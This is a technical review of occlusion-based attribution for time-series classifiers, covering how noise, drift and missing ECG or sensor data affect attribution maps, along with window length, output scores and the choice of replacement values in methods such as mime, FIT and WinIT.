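# Occlusion-based attribution for time-series models and its robustness to noisy and missing signals

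## Attribution maps, sensor signals and how signals get corrupted

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as the voltage across a person's chest, the acceleration of a wrist or the voltage on a power line. Neural networks can classify such signals, for instance into normal and abnormal heart rhythms, but their output comes without an explanation. Attribution methods provide a kind of explanation by assigning each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. Occlusion, one of the earliest of these methods, hides one part of the signal at a time and records how much the output changes. Sensors in daily use produce noisy signals with gaps, so users usually have to compute these scores from damaged input.

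Suppose a person wears a chest strap that records an electrocardiogram (ECG), the heart's electrical activity measured by electrodes on the skin. A classifier reports a premature ventricular contraction, an extra beat that starts in the lower chambers of the heart and looks broader than its neighbours. *HeartBeatAI* (2026), which presents an arrhythmia classifier, reports that in such cases the high scores in the attribution map are sharply concentrated on the broad, abnormal beat. A cardiologist would point to the same place, although the paper judged this agreement only by eye and left the comparison with boundaries drawn by cardiologists to future work. If one electrode were loose during the same few seconds, the classifier could still report the extra beat, but with the highest scores on an unremarkable stretch two seconds later.

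The two maps alone cannot show why they differ. Perhaps the classifier has switched to other evidence and the new map is right. Perhaps it still relies on the broad beat, while the attribution method has reacted to the noise. Or the first map may have been wrong all along, even though it pleased the cardiologist. In *From wrist to heart*, a review of AI on wearable ECGs, El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues (2026) list motion and variable electrode contact among the ordinary conditions of recording outside the clinic. They warn that saliency maps (another name for attribution maps) can be sensitive to noise and may not reflect how the model reaches its decision.

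### The model and its map

A time-series model here is a function *f* that takes an array *X* with *T* rows and *D* columns, one row per time step and one column per channel, and returns a single number, the model score. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) define their ECG network this way in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, with the leads (the ECG's channels) as one dimension and time as the other. The arrays vary considerably in shape. A voltage waveform from the power grid may have 640 time steps and one channel, while a window from a network of body-worn motion sensors may have 30 time steps and 113 channels.

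A classifier returns one probability per class, so an explanation has to be for a chosen class, and the choice matters when the classifier is wrong. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, explain a network that sorts voltage waveforms into 15 types of disturbance and an undisturbed class. They always compute attributions from the probability of the correct class. When the network misclassifies a waveform, their map therefore shows where evidence for the correct class remains and does not explain the mistake.

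An attribution map is a list of scores computed for one input and one model score. The finest maps have the same shape as *X*, with a score for every channel at every time step, while coarser maps have one score per segment or per channel. Schlegel and Keim (2021), in *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*, review ways of drawing these maps, mostly as colours on or behind the curve. They find these visualizations hard to read even for experts, partly because a time step with a high score may be right next to one with a score near zero.

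Gradient methods, such as the one in *HeartBeatAI*, compute importance from the derivative of the model's score with respect to the input or an inner layer of the network. Perturbation methods, such as occlusion, change part of the input, rerun the model and compare the scores.

An attribution map depends on the trained network as well as on the recording. In *Signal or noise*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks for each of nine ECG diagnoses, using the same data but different random starting weights. All of them classified well, with a mean area under the ROC curve above 0.95 for every diagnosis (1 is perfect). Yet for most of the 12 attribution methods tested, the maps from different networks on the same ECG had a mean correlation of only 0.41 to 0.65. Occlusion was not among the 12, but the results suggest that anyone comparing maps from clean and damaged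 signals should use the same network for both. Otherwise, differences between networks could be mistaken for effects of the signal damage.

### How recordings go wrong

White noise is random error that is independent from one sample to the next and has equal power at all frequencies. Amplifiers produce it, and rounding each reading to a fixed set of levels adds something close to it. For *PreEpiSeizures*, Abreu, Carmo and colleagues (2023) collected 2,721 hours of wearable recordings from people with epilepsy, using small boards that record some channels at 10 bits and others at only 6, which allows 64 distinct levels. Muscles and mains wiring also add high-frequency noise, but neither source is strictly white, since mains hum is concentrated at 50 or 60 Hz.

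Slow drift, which the ECG literature calls baseline wander, comes from breathing, sweat, body movement and poor electrode contact. Its power usually stays below 1 Hz, according to *A Human ECG Identification System Based on Ensemble Empirical Mode Decomposition*, but it can be several times as large as the QRS complex, the tall spike of each heartbeat. Drift is comparatively easy to remove because it changes much more slowly than the heartbeat. The classifier in *DeepArrhythmia* (2026), for example, uses a median filter in preprocessing to suppress the drift while preserving the shape of the beats.

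Motion artefacts are worse. When the skin under an electrode stretches, its electrical impedance changes, which adds a large wave to the recording at 1 to 10 Hz, where much of the heartbeat's waveform lies. *Reduction in the Motion Artifacts in Noncontact ECG Measurements* traces the problem mainly to friction and relative movement between body and electrode, and notes that the similar frequencies make the artefact hard to suppress. This is probably the worst case for an attribution map, since the artefact can look like what the model should detect.

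Segments of a signal can also go missing when a wireless link drops out or a battery runs flat. Abreu and colleagues sampled at 1,000 Hz. At that rate a device needs a battery of about 1,500 mAh to last one day, so someone has to change it daily and may forget. The next file can start at a different offset or amplitude, and the length of the gap is sometimes unknown. An electrode can also lose contact with the skin while the electronics stay connected, so the device keeps recording values that contain no heartbeat. *Assessing Electrocardiogram and Respiratory Signal Quality of a Wearable Device (SensEcho)* reports that signal loss usually appears as a straight line, which software will process like any other data.

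A dead channel is a gap that lasts for the whole recording. Fan, Jindal and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026), in *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data*, distinguish between losing one measurement axis, one kind of sensor (such as a gyroscope) and a whole body-worn unit. They point out that losing 30 per cent of the samples at random removes different information from losing 30 per cent through one failed unit. In their tests on a 113-channel benchmark of everyday activities, a transformer network lost about 2 points of macro-F1 (an accuracy measure out of 100 that weights all classes equally) when isolated samples or blocks of time were missing, but 8.3 points when axes failed and 5.6 when units failed.

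### A formula for the damage

Fan and colleagues write noise and gaps into one line:

*X̃* = *M* ⊙ (*X* + *σε*)

Here *X* is the clean array and *X̃* the corrupted one. The array *ε* holds independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and *σ* sets the size of the noise. The mask *M* has the same shape as *X*, with a one where a reading exists and a zero where it is missing. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Scattered zeros in *M* represent lost samples, a run of zeros down a column a missing segment, and a column of all zeros a dead channel.

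The noise comes before the mask, so a missing reading is exactly zero, with no noise on it. Fan and colleagues standardise each channel beforehand, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so zero is also the channel's average reading. A network that receives only *X̃* may be unable to tell a missing value from a typical one, so their network also receives *M* as a second input. Removing the mask-aware parts of the network barely changed macro-F1 on complete data (from 93.7 to 93.4), but lowered it from 91.6 to 83.2 when one kind of sensor dropped out at some body positions.

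The formula does not cover drift and motion artefacts, because their errors are correlated across neighbouring time steps, while the entries of *ε* are independent. Adding an array *B* inside the brackets can account for them, with *B* varying slowly for drift or containing a short burst for motion. Experiments that inject only white noise omit *B*, so an attribution map that is robust in those experiments may still be unreliable when the sensor is worn on a moving wrist.

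How large is *σ* in practice? Many papers state the noise as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which *DeepArrhythmia* defines in decibels as

SNR = 10 log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

Power is the mean of the squared values, so the root-mean-square amplitude of the noise relative to the signal is the square root of their power ratio, or 10^(−SNR/20).

| SNR | Noise power relative to signal | Noise amplitude relative to signal |
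|---|---|---|
| 30 dB | 1/1000 | about 3% |
| 20 dB | 1/100 | 10% |
| 10 dB | 1/10 | about 32% |
| 6 dB | about 1/4 | about 50% |

On a 230-volt mains supply, a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB means noise of 23 volts, and 30 dB means about 7 volts. Noise of 7 volts would not stop a person from reading the curve, but it cut the accuracy of the classifier that Chen and colleagues studied from 98.3 per cent to 50.3 per cent. That classifier had been trained only on noise-free waveforms. Whether noise is harmful depends on how the network was trained, so it can't be judged from the decibel figure alone.

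A signal-to-noise ratio in decibels also depends on what counts as signal power. An accelerometer at rest registers gravity, a constant 1 g. If that constant is included, noise at 20 dB amounts to 0.1 g and may completely mask a gentle movement. *DeepArrhythmia* computes the ratio separately for each ten-second segment and each lead. A single noise level *σ* for a whole dataset would give quiet segments a much worse ratio than active ones.

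### Robust, stable, faithful

Given *X* and *X̃*, we can distinguish three properties that the word "robust" often conflates. The *prediction* is robust if the model score, or at least the predicted class, stays about the same when *X̃* replaces *X*. The *explanation* is stable if the attribution maps of *X* and *X̃* are similar by some measure, such as rank correlation or the overlap of the highest-scored positions. The explanation is faithful if the map reflects what the model's output depends on. Stability can be measured by comparing the two maps, but checking faithfulness requires further runs of the model.

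An explanation can be unstable even when the prediction is robust. The review *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* notes that slight baseline noise or a small movement of a lead can drastically shift an ECG heatmap without changing the diagnosis. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) showed earlier, on images, that two similar inputs with the same prediction can receive very different interpretations, and that even random perturbations can change the importance scores. For time series, *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) found the typical attribution approaches neither robust nor consistent.

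Noise does not always change the maps much. *CoLaX* (2026) proposes an explanation method for time-series classifiers and tests it with Gaussian noise of *σ* between 0.005 and 0.1. If the series have unit variance, the strongest noise gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. The rank correlation between the maps with and without noise averaged 0.99 over four datasets. However, the method's developers ran this test themselves and kept only the noisy inputs on which the predicted label had not changed. They also shifted the series by one to five time steps, and the overlap of the top positions was only 0.72. This hardly counts against the method, because a good map should move by three samples when the heartbeat does.

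Chen and colleagues found a related gap for occlusion on real recordings from a power network. The classifier stayed confident, but the occlusion maps from slightly different versions of its weights disagreed more than on synthetic data (the average width of the band they covered rose from 0.111 to 0.200). This measures disagreement between networks on one input, not stability under corruption, but it shows the same pattern of a confident output with an uncertain explanation.

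*Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) argues that saliency methods should be as robust to small changes as the model itself, and that where the model is fragile, researchers should study both together. That seems right, since a map that stayed the same when noise changed the diagnosis would be suspicious. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026), which measures both stability and faithfulness on ECGs, holds that more stable explanations are more reliable because they "reflect genuine model behaviour rather than noise". This does not follow, because a map that always puts its highest scores on the middle second of the recording is perfectly stable, whatever the model does.

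An attribution map can also change when the signal is corrupted and still be correct. For example, a recording may contain two broad beats, either of which is enough for the classifier to make its diagnosis. On the clean signal, the map may favour the first beat. If the electrode then loses contact for one second and the mask *M* sets only that beat to zero, the diagnosis stays the same because the second beat is intact, and a faithful map must shift to the second beat.

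So the person with the loose electrode learns little from seeing the highlight move. They would learn more by hiding the newly highlighted stretch and checking whether the model's score falls further than when a random stretch is hidden. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* reports a similar check for gradient-based maps. Removing the highest-scoring 20 per cent of the input cut the classifier's confidence by 42.6 per cent, against 12.4 per cent when the scores were random.

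## How sliding-window occlusion computes importance

Occlusion comes from image recognition. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier recognises the object in a photograph or relies on the scene around it. They moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian, that probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the face was hidden but a ball was still visible, the most probable class became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel.

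*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf et al., 2017) credits the underlying idea to a 2008 method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, which measures how much a prediction changes when one input feature is unknown. Few classifiers accept an unknown value, and retraining a neural network without each feature in turn would take far too long. Occlusion avoids both problems by replacing the feature's value, although the replacement can itself affect the output.

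For a time series, the grey square becomes a window that covers a run of consecutive samples. The importance of window *i* is

*R*ᵢ = *f*(*X*) − *f*(*X*⁽ⁱ⁾)

As before, *f*(*X*) is the model score, and *X*⁽ⁱ⁾ is a copy of *X* with the replacement value written into window *i*. If *R*ᵢ is positive, replacing the segment lowered the score, so the segment supported the chosen class. A negative *R*ᵢ means that the segment counted against that class. If the recording is already corrupted, *X̃* replaces *X* in both terms, and occlusion adds a deliberate gap to any the sensor left.

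### From windows to a map

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a window length *w*, a stride *v* and a replacement value.
2. Run the model on the unaltered signal and store its score.
3. Copy the signal, overwrite the first *w* samples of one channel, run the model on the copy and subtract the new score from the stored one.
4. Start again from the unaltered signal with the window *v* samples further along, and continue to the end.
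5. Do the same for every other channel.
6. Give each sample the average score of all the windows that covered it.

If the stride equals the window length, each sample lies in one window and the map is constant within each window. With a shorter stride, the windows overlap, so the last step averages the scores of the windows that contain each sample. Zintgraf and colleagues average this way over image patches, as does Captum's *Occlusion* function.

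Averaging makes brief events look wider than they are. Suppose only one sample matters, and hiding it lowers the score by 0.5. At stride 1, a sample well away from the ends lies in *w* windows. If it is *d* steps from the important sample, *w* − *d* of those windows also cover the important one, so its average drop is 0.5 × (*w* − *d*)/*w*. The map shows a triangle 2*w* − 1 samples wide. With a window of 60 samples, one important sample produces a highlight 119 samples wide, which still peaks at that sample.

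Scores at the ends of the signal are less reliable. At stride 1, the first sample lies in a single window, so its score comes from one measurement instead of 60. Captum's function also cuts the last window short if it would run past the end, and a shorter window hides less. According to the documentation of xaitk-saliency's *SlidingWindow*, a similar tool for images, coverage is uneven whenever the stride does not divide the window length. A stride longer than the window leaves stretches that the method never hides.

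Computing a map takes one model run for each window in each channel, plus one for the unaltered signal. A signal with *T* samples has ⌊(*T* − *w*)/*v*⌋ + 1 full windows per channel, where the brackets mean rounding down. For one channel of 640 samples, a window of 60 and a stride of 1, that makes 581 windows and 582 runs. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used these settings on 7,500 waveforms from a simulated power grid, or about 4.4 million runs for each network. They chose a smaller network partly to limit this computation.

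A longer stride avoids most of the model runs. In the study of deployed power-quality classifiers, Chen and colleagues used a window of 64 and a stride of 8, which takes 74 runs. One map took 126 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and 93 on a graphics card, which could finish sooner because the runs are independent and can be processed together. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of channels. A motion-sensor recording with 30 time steps and 113 channels, cut into segments of five samples, needs 679 runs. Even this takes little computation compared with images. Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 to 70 minutes per photograph, partly because they ran the network ten times for each position of the patch.

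### Which output to compare

We cut an eight-second stretch of the chest-strap ECG into four two-second segments, with the broad beat in segment 2. The classifier gives a premature beat a probability of 0.90. The invented numbers below show how hiding each segment in turn affects that probability.

| Hidden segment | Probability | Drop in probability | Drop in log-odds | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
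| none | 0.90 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.60 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.04 | −0.55 | −0.04 |

Segment 2 scores far higher than the others in every column. The drops in probability add up to 0.53 rather than the output of 0.90. Occlusion scores need not sum to the output, because each one measures the effect of hiding a single segment while the rest remain. If the signal had two broad beats, each enough for the diagnosis, hiding either one would change the output little, and both could score near zero.

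Probability is the easiest score to read, and differences between probabilities always lie between −1 and 1. But probability flattens out near 0 and 1, while the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), keep growing as the model becomes more certain. In the table, occluding segment 2 lowers the log-odds by 2.60 and the probability by 0.50. If a more confident classifier starts at log-odds of 9, a probability of 0.9999, the same 2.60 reduction leaves the probability at 0.998, a drop of only 0.0015. At log-odds of 20, single-precision arithmetic stores the probability as exactly 1 both before and after occlusion, so the broad beat scores zero.

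Trained classifiers are often this confident. The entropy of a classifier's output is zero when the classifier puts all its probability on one class, and the output entropy of Chen and colleagues' network averaged 0.0045 on undamaged signals.

Within one recording, probability and log-odds rise and fall together, so even with saturation they rank the segments identically, from most supportive to most opposed, except where rounding affects the values. The ranking by size of effect can differ, though. Segment 3 has a larger effect than segment 4 in probability but a smaller one in log-odds. This matters when researchers discard the sign, as Chen and colleagues do before they compare a map with the location of an event.

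Saturation can be especially misleading when comparing recordings. On a clean signal, the classifier may give a probability of 0.9999 and the map may be faint everywhere. If noise lowers the probability to 0.90, the same evidence produces a much stronger map, even though the model may be using the broad beat as before. Rescaling each map to the same range hides this difference in strength but cannot recover scores that rounding has set to zero.

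Zintgraf and colleagues use the difference in base-2 log-odds, which they call the weight of evidence. Because log-odds are infinite at a probability of exactly 0 or 1, they first adjust each probability slightly, replacing *p* with (*pN* + 1)/(*N* + *K*), where *N* is the number of training examples and *K* is the number of classes.

With more than two classes, importance can be measured by the change in either a class's raw score, often called a logit, or its probability. A softmax function usually converts the raw scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so hiding a segment that supports two classes equally can lower both raw scores and leave both probabilities unchanged. Zintgraf and colleagues saw this difference in their maps of elephant photographs. The maps for three elephant subspecies looked similar when computed from raw scores, because the same features support all three. When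 computed from probabilities, the maps highlighted the ears, which separated one subspecies from the others. For a cardiologist, the raw score would show which segments make a beat look premature, while the probability would show which ones lead the classifier to that diagnosis rather than another.

A loss measures how wrong the output is, so it requires the correct answer. The last column of the table uses the usual loss for classifiers, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct class. Dimitrova, Kozhuharov and Petkov (2025), in *Applicability evaluation of selected xAI methods for machine learning algorithms*, used the loss as their score for networks that find pulses in simulated waveforms from a particle detector. They set 18 consecutive values to zero and plotted the total loss against the position of the gap. In all three networks, the loss rose sharply around the start of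 the pulse. Two of them had a second peak near the pulse's maximum, while the long decay afterwards had little influence. Such a map is useful to a developer with labelled data, but a hospital cannot compute the loss for an undiagnosed recording.

Some models return a whole signal, for example an estimated blood-pressure curve. To get one importance score, researchers can average the absolute difference between the output with and without the hidden segment. This score is never negative, so it shows that a segment mattered but not in which direction. Researchers can instead measure how much hiding the segment raises the model's error against the true signal. The error cannot change by more than the output does, but it can change by much less, or fall if the hidden segment was making the estimate worse.

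### How long the window should be

Chen and colleagues set the window length to one cycle of the 50 Hz mains voltage, which lasts 20 milliseconds, or 64 samples at 3,200 samples per second. They argue that this is the shortest window that removes a full period of any disturbance that repeats with the cycle. A shorter window removes only part of a cycle, so the model's response depends partly on which part is removed.

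In a pure sine wave, a quarter-cycle window filled with zeros removes 4.5 times as much signal power when centered on a peak as when centered on a zero crossing. A one-cycle window removes the same power wherever it starts. So with short windows, importance scores may rise and fall along the waveform even if the model treats every cycle alike.

To test the argument, Chen and colleagues compared four window lengths. They measured how much the highest-scored samples overlapped with the samples containing the disturbance, using intersection over union (the number of samples in both sets divided by the number in either). The maps combined results from 100 slightly different versions of the network's weights.

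| Window | Length in cycles | Overlap with the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 samples | 1/4 | 0.63 |
| 32 samples | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| 64 samples | 1 | 0.72 |
| 128 samples | 2 | 0.71 |

The average understates the difference because eight of the 15 disturbance types cover nearly the whole waveform, so almost any map overlaps them perfectly. Without those eight, the average is about 0.21 for a quarter-cycle window and 0.40 for a full cycle. But two cycles did almost as well as one, and the share of total importance that fell inside the disturbance stayed between 0.68 and 0.69 at every window length. The experiment therefore supports a window of at least one cycle, but is only weak evidence that one cycle is best.

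A window of this length locates brief events poorly. In maps from a single version of the network, the overlap was 0.26 for impulsive transients, 0.03 for notches and 0.02 for spikes, all of which are shorter than the window. The stride also limits precision. At a stride of 8, each block of eight samples shares exactly the same windows, so all eight get the same score. The edges of longer events are unreliable too, because a window at the start of a voltage sag hides normal voltage along with the sag.

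The same trade-off appears in images. Zintgraf and colleagues found that hiding a single pixel changed the output measurably, but the resulting maps made it hard to tell evidence for a class from evidence against it. Squares ten pixels wide were a good compromise, while very large ones produced blurred maps. They also point out that using larger squares does more than smooth the map. Hiding a whole region can remove evidence that survives when only one pixel of it is hidden.

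No single window length suits every heartbeat, because heart rates vary. At 125 samples per second, a beat lasts 125 samples at 60 beats per minute but only 75 at 100 beats per minute. A window that fits one patient's beats will cut through another's, so it seems sensible to compute the importance map at several window lengths and distrust any pattern that appears at only one.

### An early study on heart signals

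Resta, Monreale and Bacciu (2021), in *Occlusion-Based Explanations in Deep Recurrent Models for Biomedical Signals*, examined these choices in medical recordings. Their method, mime, hides either a whole input signal or one window at a time, without overlap. They tested it on three datasets:

- **Blood pressure:** 10,158 ten-second recordings, from which a model estimates the arterial pressure curve. The inputs are an ECG and a photoplethysmogram (PPG), an optical measurement of blood volume at the fingertip.
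- **Chest vibration:** 1,512 recordings of ECG and breathing, from which a model estimates the vibrations that the heart causes in the chest.
- **Single heartbeats:** 14,552 ECG beats, which a model classifies as healthy or diseased.

They trained three networks for each dataset, nine in all. The first was a GRU, a recurrent network that reads the signal step by step and carries a memory forward. The second, a CNN-GRU, added convolutional layers. The third, trained for comparison, had no recurrence. It was a convolutional autoencoder for the two estimation tasks and a plain feedforward network for the heartbeats.

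Hiding an entire signal shows which sensor a network relies on. Resta and colleagues did this for a GRU that estimates blood pressure, replacing the hidden signal with either zeros or the dataset mean. The table gives the average error against the true pressure curve.

| Hidden signal | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14.90 | 17.63 |
| ECG, zeros | 17.42 | 18.96 |
| PPG, zeros | 17.32 | 20.01 |
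| ECG, mean | 16.97 | 18.83 |
| PPG, mean | 18.05 | 19.80 |

On the validation set, the ECG ranks slightly above the PPG in importance when the occluded values are filled with zeros, but the PPG ranks clearly higher when they are filled with the mean. On the test set, the PPG ranks higher with either filling. Resta and colleagues conclude that the choice of filling is secondary and doesn't change which signal is most important, which fits the test set but not this validation result. The filling also mattered for the autoencoder on the chest-vibration data. Its validation error rose from 1.32 to 2.42 when the ECG was replaced with zeros, but only to 1.87 with the mean. On the test set, the two fillings gave almost identical errors.

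The relative importance of the signals also differed between networks. The CNN-GRU estimated blood pressure about as accurately as the GRU, but on the test set it lost more accuracy when the ECG was missing than when the PPG was missing. On the validation set, replacing the PPG with zeros lowered the CNN-GRU's error from 14.81 to 14.52. The error could only change if the output changed, so measuring importance by the increase in error can make an influential signal look useless.

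For the two estimation tasks, the windowed scores measure the average difference between the outputs with and without the hidden window. They grew with window length, but less than proportionally. For the blood-pressure GRU, hiding 25 ECG samples changed the output by 0.62 on average, and hiding 125 changed it by 1.43. The sensor ranking also changed with window length. At 25 samples the ECG scored higher than the PPG (0.62 against 0.52), at 75 they tied, and at 125 the PPG scored higher (1.54 against 1.43). These gaps are smaller than the reported spread, so the reversal may be due to chance, but the ranking is clearly unreliable. For the CNN-GRU, the PPG had the higher windowed score at every length, even though hiding the whole ECG had reduced accuracy more than hiding the whole PPG.

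Resta and colleagues found that setting 25 of the 187 samples in a single heartbeat to zero lowered accuracy by 13.2 percentage points for the GRU, 14.3 for the CNN-GRU and 10.9 for the feedforward network. Replacing the samples with the mean usually reduced accuracy slightly less. The loss grew with the window and then levelled off. At 125 samples, the GRU's accuracy had fallen 28.2 points, from 99.2 to 71 per cent. A classifier that labelled every beat diseased would score about the same, since 72 per cent of the beats in the dataset are diseased, so longer windows could reduce accuracy little further.

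To pick out individual segments in a classification task, mime compares the losses with and without each segment. It lists a segment as influential only if hiding it also changes the predicted class. In the four-segment example, this rule would list only segment 2. The list is easy for a physician to read, but it may be empty if the classifier is so confident that hiding any one segment doesn't change the predicted class.

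A short gap can affect a recurrent network's output long after the gap ends. Resta and colleagues divided the estimated blood-pressure curve into windows and counted those that differed from the original estimate by more than a set tolerance. When they hid 25 ECG samples, or 0.2 seconds, the GRU's output stayed outside the tolerance for 188 time steps on average, about 1.5 seconds. They report effects of up to 250 time steps, or 2 seconds, for short gaps. The autoencoder, which carries no memory forward, stayed within the tolerance throughout when they hid the ECG. A window's score for a recurrent network can therefore include errors from well after the window. Because the score is an average over the whole output, it does not show when those errors occurred.

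Resta and colleagues also compared mime with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's derivatives along a path from a reference signal to the actual one. On the feedforward heartbeat classifier, the two methods chose the same most important window, or windows directly beside each other, for 68.2 per cent of the signals. Agreement by chance is more likely when there are fewer windows. If a beat has eight windows of up to 25 samples, two random choices would agree this closely by chance 34 per cent of the time, but with four windows of up to 50 samples they would do so 62.5 per cent of the time.

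## What replaces the hidden segment

A network built for 640 samples needs 640 numbers, so hiding a segment means writing other values over it. A linear model shows what this choice does. Suppose the model score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the readings. If a segment has the reading *x* throughout and a total weight of *w*, replacing it with *b* gives an importance of

*R* = *wx* − *wb* = *w*(*x* − *b*)

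Importance therefore depends on the distance between the reading and the replacement as well as on the weight. A segment that already equals *b* scores zero, however large its weight. Changing *b* can also reverse the order of two segments:

| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading *x* | 6 | 4 |
| Weight *w* | 1 | 2 |
| Importance if *b* = 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Importance if *b* = 3, the channel mean | 3 | 2 |

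Both rankings are correct. Segment B adds more to the score than segment A when the comparison is with a reading of zero, but A adds more when it is with the channel's usual level, because B is only one unit above that level. This reversal also happens in neural networks, even though they are not linear. For example, the ECG and the PPG swapped ranks on the validation set of Resta and colleagues.

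For a linear model with non-overlapping windows, the importance scores add up to the model's score for the recording minus its score for a signal made entirely of replacement values. Occlusion always implicitly compares the recording with this replacement signal.

### Six replacements

| Replacement | Average importance in a linear model | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | *wx* | the effect of this reading compared with a reading of zero |
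| Channel mean | *w*(*x* − mean) | the effect of departing from the usual level |
| Linear interpolation | *w*(*x* − straight line) | the effect of departing from a line between the neighbouring samples |
| Added noise | 0 | sensitivity to a less exact reading |
| Samples from other recordings | *w*(*x* − dataset mean) | the effect of this reading compared with one drawn at random |
| Generated signal | *w*(*x* − expected value) | the effect of whatever the context does not predict |

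Replacing the hidden segment with zeros can produce physically impossible values. No living patient has a heart rate of zero, and an accelerometer on a resting wrist always registers gravity. The channel mean avoids impossible values, but it still puts a flat line in a signal that should oscillate, often with a sudden step at each end of the window, and the network may react to the step. For a patient whose heart always beats fast, occlusion with the dataset mean compares the patient with other people, while occlusion with the patient's own mean compares this moment with the rest of the recording.

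Linear interpolation removes the steps and preserves slow drift. It fails when the segment is nearly straight, because the replacement then almost matches the original and the importance is close to zero even if the model relies on that slope. The line also depends on only two samples, so one bad reading at the edge of the window tilts it.

Adding noise to a segment leaves the original signal in place. A broad heartbeat is still recognizable under a little noise, so a network that depends on it entirely may hardly respond. In a linear model, the positive and negative changes in the output also cancel over many draws, so researchers have to average the absolute or squared change, which loses the sign of the segment's effect.

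Samples from other recordings have realistic values, but they may not be realistic for that moment. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, compared such samples with random numbers from a uniform distribution. One test used artificial three-channel series in which the correct output changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one channel, so a correct map highlights only that spike. Random numbers scored 0.89 and real samples 0.93 on the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. But two of the channels rise steadily over time, so a value that is normal late in the series is strange near the start, and both kinds of replacement produced noisy maps.

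In *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2023) repeated the spike test with their own networks. Real samples again scored high, at 0.94, but random numbers fell to 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.33 across five training runs. Real samples seem to be the safer choice here. The advantage disappeared on hospital data. Tonekaboni and colleagues explained a network that predicts deaths in intensive care, then removed each patient's 50 highest-scored readings. The network's area under the ROC curve fell by 0.095 with maps made from random numbers and by 0.068 with maps made from real samples, a difference within the reported uncertainty.

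### Generating the missing signal

A generated replacement should fit its surroundings. Tonekaboni and colleagues propose a method called FIT (Feature Importance in Time) for models that update their prediction at every time step. It works as follows:

1. Train a recurrent network, the generator, to predict the next readings of all channels from the past, including how the channels vary together.
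2. At time *t*, keep the actual reading of the channel of interest. Draw the readings of the other channels from the generator's distribution, given the past and the reading that was kept.
3. Run the model on each draw and average its predictions.
4. Compute the importance as KL(new ‖ old) − KL(new ‖ partial).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. "New" is the prediction with all the readings at time *t*, "old" is the prediction without any of them, and "partial" is the average from step 3. FIT therefore reverses occlusion by keeping one channel and replacing the rest.

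Suppose a patient's predicted risk rises from 0.2 to 0.8 when new readings arrive. The first divergence is 0.83. Keeping only the heart rate gives a risk of 0.7, so the second divergence is 0.03 and the heart rate scores 0.81. Keeping only the blood pressure gives a risk of 0.25, so the blood pressure scores 0.17. A channel that alone would lower the risk to 0.1 scores −0.53.

FIT explains changes in the prediction. If the risk was 0.8 before the new readings and is still 0.8 afterwards, the first divergence is zero, and no channel can score above zero. FIT therefore gives no credit to readings that keep a high risk high or to readings whose effect comes later.

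Leung and colleagues designed WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time) for delayed effects. Its generator uses the readings before time *a* to produce one channel's values from *a* to a later time *b*. The model then predicts for time *b* using these values, averaged over three draws, and WinIT records the absolute change in the predicted probabilities. It repeats this, replacing only the values from *a* + 1 to *b*, and subtracts the second result from the first to get the importance of the reading at *a*. Hiding that reading alone would often change little, because the readings after it carry much of the same information. WinIT averages the importance over several prediction times, ten in most of the experiments.

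When Leung and colleagues delayed the change in the correct output until two steps after the spike, WinIT still scored 0.996. FIT's score fell from 0.80 to 0.002, and the score for occlusion with real samples fell from 0.94 to 0.005.

FIT and WinIT also changed the way predictions are compared, so these results do not show that generated signals are better replacements. On the hospital data, the differences were smaller and less consistent. When Leung and colleagues removed the 50 highest-scored readings, the area under the ROC curve fell by 0.099 for WinIT, 0.073 for FIT and 0.067 for occlusion with random numbers. But when Tonekaboni and colleagues explained a network that predicts treatments such as ventilation, random numbers did slightly better than FIT (0.058 against 0.050).

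Generated replacements can also mislead. WinIT's generator is not given the other channels' values during the hidden segment, so it may produce a calm heart rate while the recorded blood pressure collapses. A good generator causes a different problem, because it restores whatever the context predicts. In a perfectly regular ECG, it can reproduce each hidden heartbeat almost exactly, so every beat scores close to zero, even though the classifier may have used those beats to identify the rhythm as normal. An unexpected broad beat would still stand out. Because generated replacements measure what a segment adds to its surroundings, they are better suited to finding unusual events than to explaining why a recording is normal.

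### When the input looks strange

When a classifier is trained on complete ECGs, its training data contains no examples of two seconds of flat line in the middle of a normal rhythm. If replacing the broad beat with zeros lowers its predicted probability of a premature beat from 0.90 to 0.40, the drop may come from removing the evidence, or from the flat line being too unlike the training data for the classifier to give a sensible output. This out-of-distribution objection to occlusion applies to any replacement that the training data would not contain.

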